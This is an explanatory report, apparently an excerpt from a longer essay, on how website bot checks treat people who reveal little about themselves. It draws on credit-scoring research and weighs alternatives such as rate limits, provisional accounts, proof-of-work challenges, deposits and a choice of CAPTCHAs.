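The researchers mainly wanted to catch more bots by looking for contradictions, such as an iPhone that reports no touchscreen. Adding their rules raised DataDome's detection rate from 55% to 77% and BotD's from 47% to 71%. However, the rules also flagged every request from Tor Browser, because its reported time zone didn't match the location of the Tor exit. The researchers considered this acceptable because Tor probably has less than 1% of the browser market, and suggested giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking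 them. A site could also ignore time zones for addresses on the public list of Tor exits, but then bots would have a reason to use Tor.

Their rules flagged no requests from Safari or from Chrome with either of two popular ad blockers. These tools block trackers without changing the browser's details. But according to Castle, if an ad blocker stops the detector's script, a site can't tell the visitor from a simple bot that doesn't run JavaScript.

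Castle also compared Firefox with LibreWolf, a version of Firefox with stricter privacy settings, on the same computer. LibreWolf reported a different screen size, colour depth and number of processor cores, and withheld information about the graphics chip. It reported Iceland's time zone, although the computer was in France. Each oddity is weak evidence, but a detector that combines them may flag the visitor as lying about the browser.

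### Better privacy, worse treatment

Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, published in June 2026, argues that browsers have caused part of this problem by protecting their users. Browser fingerprints and IP addresses help advertisers track people, but they also help websites recognise bots. As browsers hide more of them, websites set more CAPTCHAs, demand more logins and block more visitors. In a companion post for engineers, Mozilla describes a dilemma for users, who must either give up some privacy or get worse treatment the more effectively they protect it.

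Mozilla makes Firefox and is designing a remedy based on anonymous credentials, so it has reason to emphasise the problem. It gives no figures, and its claim that sites routinely block VPN users indiscriminately is much stronger than the Delft measurements support. Those found blocked pages or CAPTCHAs on about 1% of sites, but they are five years old, and websites may have become stricter since.

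The browser tests only partly fit Mozilla's account. Tor Browser offers the strongest protection and fared worst, but Safari's users kept some privacy without being treated any worse. Safari is the second most popular browser, so a site owner would soon notice if a detector refused its users, whereas Brave has about 1% of the market. People who protect their privacy in a common way probably get better treatment than people who do it in an unusual way, even if both reveal equally little.

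### Google's phone check

Some checks depend on a particular company's software, which shuts out people who avoid that company. In April 2026 Google introduced Cloud Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA that is also meant to detect AI agents. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* reported that after a suspicious action, such as a risky order, visitors would have to scan a QR code with a smartphone instead of solving an image puzzle. On Android, this requires Google Play services, a package of Google software that comes with the official version of the system. People who install Google-free versions such as LineageOS, often to send Google less data, don't have it. The report names microG, a substitute for the package, as a possible workaround, although it also contacts Google's servers.

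By 28 July 2026, Google's help page described the phone check as an experimental type of challenge, still in preview. Google offered visual and audio challenges to anyone who couldn't complete it. The heise online report doesn't mention these alternatives, so Google may have added them later, or the report may have left them out. The phone check still required a recent version of Play services on Android, or iOS 15 or later on an iPhone, plus an extra app for iOS versions before 16.4. Someone with a Google-free phone would therefore fail the phone check but could try a visual or audio challenge instead.

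That alternative may not last. A bot can choose the visual challenge as easily as a person can, and Mozilla says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. The evidence on newer puzzles is less clear, but if Mozilla is right, the phone check will stop few capable bots while the alternative exists. Google would then have a reason to make the alternative harder or remove it. That would also shut out people with no smartphone, most of whom aren't trying to hide anything.

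### Disabled people

Disabled people can appear opaque because of how they use a computer. According to *FP-Inconsistent*, DataDome's script records the position and timing of mouse movements and clicks. People who rely on a screen reader or a keyboard produce few or none of these signals. The list of signals doesn't show how much weight DataDome gives each one, so these visitors may score as well as anyone else.

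A site may challenge visitors who score badly, and every kind of challenge is impossible for some people. Blind people can't solve visual puzzles, deaf people can't solve audio ones, and people who are both can't solve either. A screen reader may also talk over an audio challenge while the listener looks for the answer box. Google's phone check requires a blind person at a computer to point a camera at a code they can't see, though Google also supports a "Click to Verify" button on iPhones and iPads.

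A low score and a hard challenge can together produce a much higher refusal rate than either would alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that a site challenges 60% of screen-reader users because they don't move a mouse, and 70% of those challenged pass. The site then refuses 18% of screen-reader users. If it challenges 5% of its other human visitors and 95% of those pass, it refuses one in 400 of them, so the rate for screen-reader users is 72 times as high. Working out how often a site refuses disabled people therefore requires knowing how often it challenges them, as well as the success rate for audio challenges.

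More attempts help only some of the people who fail. A person who fails because of background noise may pass on the second try, but someone who is hard of hearing will probably fail every time.

### Groups without a refusal rate

To measure how often a check wrongly refuses people, researchers need visitors they know are people. For *FP-Inconsistent*, researchers gave a private link to students at their university and received 2,206 requests. Their rules wrongly flagged about 3% of those requests. The researchers suspect that the flagged students were experimenting with tools that disguise a browser.

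Most of the other figures don't measure how many people are refused. The Delft theses counted websites that block a VPN, but the effect on a subscriber depends on which sites they use. Someone whose bank is among them is locked out every time. Cloudflare's study compared how often IP addresses hit a rate limit, but didn't count the people using them.

None of these studies gives a rate for how often checks wrongly refuse VPN subscribers, users of Chinese proxy services, owners of Google-free phones, disabled people, people with a new device, or people behind CGNAT or an employer's proxy. For users of Brave and Tor Browser, the only rates come from a few hundred requests that researchers made on their own devices.

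A vendor's overall error rate can't fill these gaps. Roundtable, for example, could have its 0.2% error rate even if its product refused everyone in a group that makes up one in 1,000 visitors. A vendor could test one group separately without a large project. If it asked 200 screen-reader users to visit a site and its detector refused none of them, the vendor could be about 95% confident that the true refusal rate for similar users was below 1.5%.

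## What thin credit files show about people with little history

Lenders have been dealing with people without a history much longer than websites have, and economists have studied the results. Credit bureaus, which keep records of people's loans and payments, can estimate how many adults have no record, and lenders can see whether the people they accept repay. A credit record with too little information for a reliable score is called a thin file.

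### How many adults have no score

In 2020, 2.7% of American adults, about 7 million people, had no credit record, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) report *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025). Another 9.8%, about 25 million people, had a record but no credit score, because the record held too little information (3.9% of adults) or nothing recent (5.9%). In total, about one adult in eight had no score.

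The CFPB now estimates that 5.8% of adults had no credit record in 2010, down from its older and much better-known figure of 11%. In effect, almost half of the people it had called "credit invisible" did have records, which its original sample left out because they contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The CFPB also made a smaller mistake in the other direction by counting files that held only lenders' inquiries. The corrections raised the share of adults with an unscored record in 2010 from 8.3% to 12.7%.

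Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the research group FinRegLab, apply the old percentages to a recent population count and estimate that 50 million adults have no score. The CFPB's figures for 2020 give about 32 million. FinRegLab's *Study Shows Cash Flow Data Can Expand Small Business Lending* (2025) reports a larger group, about one-third of adults, with thin files or none, probably because it includes people whose scores rest on only one or two accounts.

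People in the industry drew opposite lessons from the correction. According to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*, Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, compared having no record to a fear of flying and suggested that such a rare problem might need only case-by-case help. Jennifer Tescher, who runs the Financial Health Network, said that people with a file but no score now deserve more attention. Tescher's view fits the numbers better, since there are more than three times as many people with a file but no score as people with no record.

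### Why scores predict less well for some groups

Having a score doesn't solve the problem if the score is unreliable. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used credit records for 50 million American consumers to test how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, predicted which mortgage applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on some other debt within two years. The main measure was the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. This measure was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

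Blattner and Nelson found that changing the model's design had little effect on the gap, even with advanced machine learning. Design was a possible cause because American law forbids scoring models to use race, and a model trained mostly on one group may work poorly for others. They built their own models from up to 219 items in the credit records, first training a separate model for each group and then giving the groups equal weight in a single model.

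The records themselves mattered more. The score achieved 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Sparse records, past defaults and little variety in loan types together accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap. Most of the rest was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that these applicants' incomes may be less stable, which would make a first default harder to predict. If so, longer records would make the scores more accurate but wouldn't close the gap completely.

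### How noise alone changes decisions

An unreliable score can change who gets a loan even if nobody is prejudiced and every group is equally creditworthy. Suppose creditworthiness follows the same normal distribution in two groups of applicants, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The lender sees only a score, which is creditworthiness plus a random error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 1.1 in the second. Both standard deviations are invented, but the second is 2.2 times the first to match Blattner and Nelson's estimate of the difference between minority and other mortgage applicants.

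A lender who knows how noisy each score is will not take it at face value. If σ is the standard deviation of the error, the best estimate is

estimated quality = score / (1 + σ²)

The noisier the score, the closer this estimate is to the average of 0. A score of +1 gives an estimate of 0.8 in the first group but only 0.45 in the second. A lender that requires an estimate of at least 0.5 would approve an applicant from the first group and refuse one from the second with the same score. A score of −1 gives estimates of −0.8 and −0.45, so a lender that requires at least −0.5 would refuse the applicant from the first group and approve the one from the second.

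| Bar on estimated quality | Approved with little noise (0.5) | Approved with more noise (1.1) | Approved with perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 29% | 23% | 31% |
| −0.5 | 71% | 77% | 69% |

Having little information therefore hurts a group when the bar is above the average applicant, and helps it when the bar is below. The lender makes more mistakes than the approval rates show. With the higher bar, it refuses 24% of the people in the first group who are good enough, and 49% of those in the second. With the lower bar, it approves the same percentages of the people from each group who aren't good enough.

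Blattner and Nelson simulated the American mortgage market with a more detailed model of this kind, which included other information about applicants and allowed average risk to differ between groups. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of other applicants, so in the model the average minority applicant fell below the approval cutoff. Making the scores equally precise for both groups raised minority approvals by 8 percentage points and closed about half of the approval gap.

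Lenders also approved only about 35% of low-income applicants, but making scores equally precise narrowed the gap for this group by just 0.8 points. Better scores revealed some good applicants the lenders had been refusing, but also some bad ones they had been approving. The estimates for this group rest on weaker evidence, but they suggest that more information doesn't always get more people accepted.

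### What lenders never learn about the people they refuse

Someone who is refused a loan can't build a record by repaying it. The next lender sees the same thin file and may refuse for the same reason. The first lender never finds out whether it made a mistake. Blattner and Nelson call this lasting effect "credit score hysteresis", in which unequal access to credit leads to unequal records later.

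Researchers call the lender's side of this problem selective labels, because the lender learns the outcome only for people it selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) compares it to bail, where a judge sees whether defendants reoffend before trial only if they are released.

A lender that ignores the people it refused can badly overrate its own model. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that kept retraining its model on the customers it had accepted. When the lender tested the model on accepted customers, it expected about 1.4% of its future borrowers to default, compared with 21% when the model was tested on a representative group of applicants.

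Treating every refusal as correct was worse still. Kozodoi and colleagues tested this on applications to Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. A model trained only on accepted customers scored 0.80 on the measure Blattner and Nelson used. When the researchers also labelled every refused applicant as a defaulter, the score fell to 0.67. A website that counts each refused visitor as a bot and trains on those labels makes the same mistake. When the researchers used their method, guessing outcomes only for refused applicants whose cases looked fairly clear, the score rose to 0.82.

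Blattner and Nelson found two ways to observe some of the missing outcomes. More than 90% of the mortgage applicants had another kind of loan, so the researchers could check whether applicants who were refused a mortgage kept up payments on a car loan or credit card. Banks also lend more freely just before regulators examine their lending in poorer areas, and the researchers used those extra loans to see how borderline applicants repay. Neither method helps with someone who has never borrowed and isn't near the borderline.

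### Approving some people at random

The most direct way to learn about refused applicants is to approve some of them. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers it had accepted normally. Kozodoi and colleagues put its usual acceptance rate at 20% to 40%, which implies that between 16% and 27% of the people it normally refused would have repaid, if the two sets of borrowers are comparable.

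On terms typical of the researchers' profit estimates (a $375 loan at 17.33% interest, with the lender losing half of what a defaulter owed), the random loans that produced this knowledge would have lost about $80 each, or almost $160,000 in total. Around 1,300 borrowers also failed to repay on time, and the debt may have left some of them worse off than if they had been refused.

*Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes another online lender, which approved every application for three weeks after previously approving only 44%. In the earlier data, it had approved 37% of first applications and 49% of later ones. Part of that difference may come from who chose to apply again, but it fits the idea that a first loan is the hardest to get.

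Lenders can reduce the cost by experimenting only on doubtful cases. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender that charged the equivalent of 200% a year. Loan officers first rejected 705 clearly unsuitable applicants, which left 787 whom they would normally have refused but who might have been creditworthy. A computer then chose 325 of these at random for the officers to approve. The officers' pay gave them a reason to be cautious, and only 53% of the chosen applicants got a loan.

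Of the borderline applicants who got loans, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those the lender approved normally. These loans probably made a profit, though less than ordinary ones. But the officers chose which of the 325 to accept and presumably favoured the safest, so the repayment rate for all 787 might have been lower.

The experiment also shows that one small loan can help someone out of the trap. After a little over a year, applicants chosen for a second look were 7.6 percentage points more likely to have a credit score than those who weren't. After two years the difference was still 6.7 points. Their scores were no lower, which is some evidence that the loans didn't lead people into unpayable debt. The chosen applicants were also 11 percentage points more likely to have a job 6 to 12 months after applying, although they showed some signs of greater stress.

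### Other records, and what they reveal

Lenders can also use information from outside the usual credit file, such as cash-flow data, which records the money going into and out of a bank account. Zhao and Cochran added this data to models based on credit records and tested them on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The gains were modest. With a conventional model and a strict limit on risk, the approval rate rose from 65.2% to 65.7%. Switching to machine learning without adding the cash-flow data raised the approval rate to 67.7%.

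When bank data were added, the same conventional model's approvals among people with low to moderate incomes fell from 40.3% to 38.5%, and the share of future defaulters it approved fell from 6.7% to 5.6%. The invented example implies that approvals should have risen, because the bar was above this group's average applicant. But the example assumes that better information leaves the lender's average estimate unchanged. Bank data also reveal income and savings, which may have made the group as a whole look riskier.

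Zhao and Cochran's sample contained few people with thin files. They expect bank data to help such people more, but say they can't be sure. The evidence on young business owners, who often have short records, is somewhat encouraging. NBER's *Underwriting Based on Cash Flow Helps Younger Entrepreneurs Access Credit* reports that among those under 35, switching to a model with cash-flow data would help 137 people for every 100 it hurt, which means 42% of the people affected would be worse off.

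Where few people have credit records, lenders may have to rely on other data. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) notes that many African lenders use records of mobile-phone payments. It cites a study of M-Shwari, a Kenyan mobile-phone lending service, in which 34% of eligible people took a loan. The loans made people about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essentials when their income fell.

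People can also build a record deliberately. Some landlords report rent payments to credit bureaus, which gives tenants with no loans some credit history. A secured credit card requires a deposit, so the bank risks little while the customer builds a record of payments. But a late rent payment may go on the record too, and people who can't spare the deposit can't get the card.

All these remedies require people to reveal more. Cash-flow data, for example, gives a lender real-time information on income, expenses, balances and payments, according to American Banker's *How payment leaders can use cash-flow insights to boost lending*.

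The lender can see what someone earns, owns and spends almost as it happens. A bank statement may also show payments to a clinic, a church or a divorce lawyer. Monedo held 2,409 pieces of information about each applicant. Correcting a model to account for applicants the lender refused also means keeping their data, even though they got no loan. Kozodoi and colleagues say keeping this data raises "thorny questions" about privacy.

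Similarly, a website that accepts a phone number in place of a missing cookie helps someone with a new laptop more than a Tor user who is trying not to be identified.

### What carries over to bot detection

The threshold matters for websites too. A visitor the ticket seller knows nothing about has a 30% chance of being a bot, which is the share of bots among all its visitors. That visitor gets in if the site blocks only those with more than a 50% chance of being a bot, but would be blocked from a password-change page where the threshold is 1%.

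In the loan example, the lender treats a noisy score as weak information and moves its estimate towards the average. The ticket seller instead counts missing signals as evidence that the visitor is a bot, which raises its estimate from 30% to 72%. Opaque visitors therefore face a problem beyond noise, and they would do better if the seller treated them like loan applicants with noisy scores.

Like someone refused credit, a person refused by a website can't build up a record of good conduct there, so their next visit looks no better than the first. Lenders can fix this more easily, because they find out within months whether a borrower has repaid. Websites rarely learn for certain whether a visitor was human. A ticket seller may get clues from disputed payments or from tickets that reappear on resale sites, but a news site that serves an article to an unknown visitor may never learn anything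 more about them.

Random approval could still work where later events reveal enough about who was admitted. If the ticket site has 100,000 visits with the usual mix, 25,000 of them are opaque, and admitting a random 1% of those would let in about 180 bots and 70 people. If the seller could later tell the bots from the people, it could estimate the share of people among opaque visits to within about 6 percentage points. But a bot can try again far more easily than a loan applicant can. A bot that makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance, has a 63% chance of getting in at least once.

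Another difference is that people can seldom use a thin file to hide a bad record. Some fraudsters invent or steal identities, but an ordinary borrower can't delete a bad record, because the credit bureau keeps it. A lender can therefore approve more people with thin files without giving many defaulters a way to hide among them. Bots can delete their cookies, so if the ticket seller began to admit all opaque visitors because 28% of them were people, more bots would delete their cookies and that share would soon fall.

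## Giving limited access instead of refusing

Instead of refusing the 250 opaque visits, the ticket seller can let every visitor in and limit how much each one can do. A bot that gets in then does less damage, which raises the threshold for refusing a visitor. For example, the news site loses 10 cents when it refuses a reader and a dollar when a scraper copies 1,000 articles, so it should refuse anyone with more than a 9% chance of being a bot. If it stops every visitor after 10 articles, a scraper costs it only a cent, and the threshold rises to 91%. A visitor with a 72% chance of being a bot should then get in, even though the site has no new information about them.

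### Rate limits

Rate limits work because bots usually try to make many more requests than people do. Suppose the 70 opaque people on the ticket site make five requests each, and the 180 opaque bots try to make 1,000 each. Without a limit, the server receives 350 requests from people and 180,000 from bots. With a cap of 10 requests per session (a run of requests that the site links together, usually by a cookie), the people notice nothing and the bots get only 1,800 requests through.

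Cloudflare points out that an overloaded server with no signals to go on can only drop requests at random. This would be far worse for people. If the server could handle only a tenth of the requests, a person making five would have a one in 100,000 chance of getting them all through at the first attempt.

But the cap fails if bots can keep starting new sessions. A bot that deletes its cookie looks like a new visitor and gets a new allowance, so it can still make 1,000 requests by opening 100 sessions of 10. Mozilla therefore argues that a limit must be tied to something scarce that an attacker can't easily replicate. Its examples include email addresses, phone numbers and paid subscriptions, and it notes that even maintaining a free account takes some work.

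How scarce this thing must be depends on what the bot earns. If a new identity costs c, the cap is k requests per identity, and each request is worth v to the operator, the bot loses money when

c > k × v

If a page copied from a news site is worth a tenth of a cent and each identity is limited to 10 pages, scraping loses money once an identity costs more than a cent. A reseller who makes $50 on each concert ticket and can buy four per account would pay up to $200 for an account. Requiring an email address might therefore protect the news site but not the concert tickets. Halving either limit doubles the cost per page or ticket, just as doubling the price of an identity would.

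Many sites tie the limit to the network address, which harms people who share one, while bots with many addresses escape it. In April 2025, Baptiste reported in *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers* that scrapers were visiting the wiki of OpenWrt, which makes software for home routers, from a huge number of home addresses, mostly in Brazil, making the traffic "extremely difficult to rate-limit or block". Some AI agents also spread their traffic. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six agents visit test websites. The cloud versions of BrowserUse and Skyvern arrived through 35 and 34 different networks, and at most 2% of their addresses appeared to belong to data centres.

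A site can also set several limits, depending on how much a visitor reveals. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has good reason to limit scrapers. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's newspaper, reported that the bandwidth used to download Wikimedia's images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs. In March 2026, the foundation began to limit requests to its APIs, the channels through which software fetches its data. It allows 500 requests an hour from software that reveals only its IP address, 1,000 from a browser whose user hasn't logged in, and 10,000 from a bot that logs in (Wikimedia, 2026). Bots approved by a wiki's volunteers get far more. Even the lowest limit is more than enough for a person who reveals little to look things up by hand.

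The limits also affected at least one heavy user who wasn't a scraper. Piotr Gackowski, a volunteer who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, complained that two tools for describing images had effectively stopped working. At eight hours a day, that is more than 400 edits an hour, and each edit may take several requests. Kinzler (2026), a Wikimedia engineer, replied that Wikimedia "can't distinguish them from commercial scrapers" and that the tools should have their users log in, which is reasonable for someone who already has an account. Wikimedia wanted to reduce unauthenticated automated requests, which made up about 33% of API requests at the end of 2025, but that baseline doesn't show whether the limits worked.

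Limits do less harm when they apply to the requests that put the most load on a server. Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications, began setting limits by type of request in July 2026. In *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026), Crossref predicts that the change will affect a small number of users who send many complex requests from several addresses, and that most others won't notice. SQLite (2025), a database project facing heavy traffic from addresses all over the world, considered ending anonymous access only to the web address under attack.

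A badly chosen measure can restrict people who are doing ordinary things. OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, limits how much data each user can download. Stillhart (2026) complained in *Bandwidth limit has become trivial to hit* that just opening a dense city such as Zürich in the map editor can exceed that limit.

### Provisional accounts

A site can let newcomers take part immediately but limit what they can do until they have built up a record. *What happens when VGI is threatened?* (2025) recounts how OpenStreetMap adopted such a rule after vandalism that its Israeli community reported on 20 October 2023. A new account can make 1,000 edits an hour on its first day, enough to add about 200 simple buildings. The allowance rises to 100,000 an hour over the first week.

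HeiGIT's *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers* tests the first-day limit on the records of 132,423 people who started mapping in 2023, before the limit existed. The limit would have stopped 3,304 of them (2.5%) at some point. OpenStreetMap blocked only 294 of these for vandalism. Most of the others were probably harmless, since 1,904 of the 3,304 were working on humanitarian maps, often at events where beginners spend a few hours tracing buildings. But another 134 newcomers, whose accounts no longer exist, made 69% of the batches of edits that would have hit the limit. Some of them were vandals, but the records don't show how many.

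A higher limit would have affected far fewer people. A limit of 2,000 edits an hour would have affected 312 humanitarian mappers instead of 1,904. A limit of 5,000 would have affected 352 of all newcomers instead of 3,304, and still stopped about half of the batches. HeiGIT recommends 2,000 or 2,500. These figures come from old records, so they don't show how vandals would respond to the limit, and a patient vandal could wait a week.

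Stopping someone partway through a task can also do damage. In August 2025, Woazboat reported in *Add the ability to rate limit edits* that someone with a new account had hit the limit during an upload, which scrambled the buildings they were editing. A site can avoid this by checking that the whole upload fits within the limit before saving any of it.

Wikimedia gives a temporary account to anyone who edits without logging in, and a cookie links that person's later edits to the account. Moderators can then block one browser instead of an IP address that other people may share. Wikimedia's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compares the 30 days before and after four large sites, including the English Wikipedia, introduced these accounts in November 2025. The numbers of edits, new registrations and blocks didn't change significantly, but a smaller share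 of the blocks were on IP addresses. This suggests that a site can hold anonymous visitors responsible for their conduct without driving many people away.

Anyone who deletes the cookie gets a new temporary account, so the problem of scarcity returns. In December 2025 Wikimedia cut the number of temporary accounts a visitor could create from six a day to two, and added limits of four a week and six a month. Wikimedia's *Update temporary account creation rate limits* explains that the change was aimed at both vandals who clear their cookies and well-meaning people who edit in private windows, whom Wikimedia wanted to encourage to register. One user objected that the limit would stop a third person from editing on the same public computer in a day. Wikimedia agreed that this could happen but expected it to be rare, and it now directs anyone who hits the limit to the registration page. According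 to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page, people who block cookies get a new account for every edit, so they reach the daily limit after two edits. The November comparison ended before the stricter limits began, so it doesn't measure their effect.

Another option is to hold a newcomer's posts for a while before publishing them. Honest visitors have to wait, but readers never see the spam if a moderator deletes it first. This fails if the queue grows too long. Suppose the 70 opaque people submit one comment each and the 180 bots submit ten each. A moderator who reads 60 comments an hour would need about 31 hours to read them all. If each account is limited to one waiting comment, the queue shrinks to 250 and takes about four hours. But bots that can open more accounts will lengthen it again.

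### Small computing tasks

A site can require a visitor's browser to do a calculation instead of requiring the visitor to provide personal information. Anubis, a free program that appeared in 2025, sends the browser a piece of text. The browser must find a number that, when added to the text, produces a SHA-256 hash starting with enough zeros. A hash is a long code that can only be found by calculating it, so the browser tries numbers until one works. Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so finding a hash that starts with four zeros takes an average of 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts. A person who withholds signals needs no history, phone or account, and waits less than a second on a fast device. By default, one correct answer gives access for a week.

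Finding a hash that starts with four zeros takes a bot operator almost no computing time. Ormandy found in *Anubis* that a small cloud computer from Google's free tier could make about two million attempts a second. At that rate, it could solve the task for 11,508 websites in about six minutes and get a week's access to each.

Every additional zero multiplies the work by 16, but raising the difficulty harms people before it harms bots. semiquaver, a commenter on a programmers' forum, reported that an iPhone 17 made about 100,000 attempts a second in its browser, but more than 200 million with a program written for its chip. Those speeds imply these average times:

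| Zeros required | Average attempts | In the phone's browser | With the special program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | 0.0003 seconds |
| 5 | 1 million | 10 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| 6 | 17 million | 168 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

Bot operators can write special programs to solve the tasks, while most people use the browser they have. Luck also affects the wait, since about one visitor in 20 needs more than three times the average number of attempts. With six zeros, those visitors wait over eight minutes on a new iPhone, and longer on an old phone. Ryabitsev-Prime, who helps run the website of the Linux kernel, saw evidence of bots solving tasks with five zeros, and said that requiring six left the site usable "only to extremely patient people".

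Some administrators have still found Anubis useful. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, said it was reducing the load on attacked servers "a lot". GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, reported good results before moving to a commercial service.

Tests by Fayolle and colleagues suggest why Anubis can help even though its task takes so little computation. It stopped three simple scrapers that can't run JavaScript, but none of the three browser automation tools or six AI agents. If most unwanted traffic comes from simple scrapers, making visitors run a script may be enough to reduce the load. A site could then require a hash with just one leading zero, which an old phone could find almost instantly. The check would still shut out people who disable JavaScript, and Ormandy first ran into Anubis when it blocked a visit from something other than a desktop browser.

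A site could give people a slower copy instead of refusing them. In August 2026, developers of GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell, discovered that a scraper was getting past Anubis, their bot check. Simon (2026) suggested giving everyone who hadn't logged in a read-only copy of the site on a separate server. Scrapers could then slow down that copy but not the main site. Logged-out people would share the slow server with them but could still read everything.

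### Refundable deposits

A deposit could make new identities expensive without permanently charging honest visitors. Each visitor would pay a sum and get it back after a period without abuse. If the site catches a share q of abusive accounts, and each account earns its operator v, a deposit of D makes abuse unprofitable when

q × D > v

If the site catches 40% of spam accounts and each earns 50 cents, a deposit above $1.25 is enough to make spamming unprofitable. At the same catch rate, resellers who earn $200 per account would have to face a deposit above $500.

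The $500 deposit would exclude fans too poor to go without the money for a month, even if the site returned every cent. Someone without a bank card might be unable to pay even $1.25, and a card payment would also reveal a Tor user's identity to the site. If the site wrongly kept the deposits of 2% of honest fans, the average loss would be $10 a fan, but those 2% would each lose $500.

Nobody seems to have published a field trial of refundable deposits for website visitors. Paid subscriptions are the nearest common practice, and Mozilla notes that they cost an attacker the same as a real user. But an attacker may earn the money back, so a reseller may be willing to pay a price that is too high for a fan.

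### A choice of challenges

A challenge still requires some evidence that a person is present, but offering several kinds lets people pick one they can do. If 90% of people who withhold signals can solve a visual puzzle, 80% can solve an audio one, and the two abilities are unrelated, a site that accepts either puzzle refuses only 2% of them. The figure may be higher in practice, because people who can't solve one puzzle may be more likely to have trouble with the other.

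Bot operators can also choose the easier challenge. Fayolle and colleagues tested 16 combinations of agent, model and settings. Four passed Prosopo, an open-source CAPTCHA, and 14 passed Cloudflare's Turnstile. A site that accepted either would have admitted 15 of the 16, while one that required both would have admitted three. But requiring both also shuts out anyone who can't complete one of them, and Fayolle and colleagues warn that several CAPTCHAs in a row may make a site much harder to use.

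Wikimedia's sign-up figures give a rough idea of whether an extra check drives people away. *Establish baselines for account creation behaviour* reports that in the first three weeks of January 2026, 20.0% of people who started the registration form completed it on the eight wikis that used hCaptcha, compared with 20.1% on the others. On phones, a smaller share finished with hCaptcha (26.2%) than without it (31.8%), but on desktop computers a larger share did (17.6% compared with 16.0%). The wikis are in different languages and Wikimedia didn't assign hCaptcha to them at random, so the check may not have caused either difference. Wikimedia had also chosen a mode that rarely shows a puzzle, according to *Decide hCaptcha enterprise trial configuration*.

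Those averages also reveal little about people with unusual equipment. In a June 2026 test for its hCaptcha editing trial, Wikimedia (2026) found that editing and account creation still worked in several old browsers, including Firefox 49 from 2016. But according to Wikimedia's *hCaptcha*, there are no plans to support visitors without JavaScript, because this would give bad actors "a very easy opening". A site worried about such an opening could let these visitors make one or two edits a day, subject to approval, so that bots using the same route would gain little.

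### When a single act does the harm

Limited access works best against what Mozilla calls "volumetric abuse", such as scraping and spam, which people couldn't feasibly do by hand. If each of the 180,000 bot requests on the ticket site costs a tenth of a cent, a cap that cuts them to 1,800 reduces the damage from $180 to $1.80.

Other harms take only one act. Suppose each of the 180 bots has a different customer's stolen password. Each bot can log in and spend that customer's money in fewer than ten requests, so the cap stops none of them. If each customer loses $500, the total loss is $90,000.

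Votes and surveys have a similar weakness. In the earlier example, 50 bots more than doubled a survey's estimate of drug use. Limiting each visitor to one reply would not have helped, because each bot replied only once. The organisers would have to stop one operator from posing as 50 people, which may justify a stronger check.

Some attacks combine both kinds of harm. An operator with a list of stolen passwords may have to try thousands before one works, and a cap on failed attempts slows this down. The site also needs to check the login that succeeds. Counting failures for each account stops an operator from evading the cap by changing IP addresses, but it also lets anyone lock the owner out by deliberately typing wrong passwords. Lengthening the wait a little before each new attempt does less harm than locking the account.

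A stronger check need not cover the whole visit. Someone with a new laptop can browse for tickets and read reviews without proving anything, and confirm a code sent to their email only when they try to change the account's password. A delay can also help. If the site notifies the owner and waits a day before changing the password, a real owner loses a day, while a thief fails if the owner sees the message in time. The mildest response that is likely to be adequate depends on the action:

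| Action | Main harm from bots | Mildest adequate response |
|---|---|---|
| Reading articles | Server load and copying | A cap on pages, then slower service |
| Running complex searches | Server load | A lower cap on those searches only |
| Posting a first comment | Spam | A short delay, with one comment waiting at a time |
| Editing a shared map | Mass vandalism | An hourly allowance that grows with good conduct |
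| Trying to log in | Password guessing | Longer waits after each failure |
| Changing a password | Account takeover | Confirmation through an existing contact, or a day's delay |
| Buying scarce tickets | Resale | A cap per payment card, with a check on large orders |
| Answering a survey | A false estimate | Accepting the reply, then screening it before counting it |
| Voting in a binding poll | A false result | Proof of eligibility and a limit of one vote per person |

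Some field evidence supports the responses to scraping and mass editing, though much of it is incomplete. The Wikimedia and OpenStreetMap figures don't cover account takeovers, ticket sales, surveys or votes, so the rows for those cases rest mainly on reasoning about costs.

Survey and vote organisers need to handle suspected bots differently because they can correct mistakes at different times. A researcher who finds 50 suspicious replies can remove them and recalculate the estimate. After a secret ballot, nobody can pick out the votes cast by bots, so the check has to come before the vote.

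## Anonymous credentials, and people who have none

Someone with a new laptop who solves a puzzle on one website has to solve another on the next, because the second site has no record of the first result. The two sites could share an ID number for that person, but then they could also use it to track them across the web. An anonymous credential lets people prove the result to the second site without revealing who they are.

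### How Privacy Pass works

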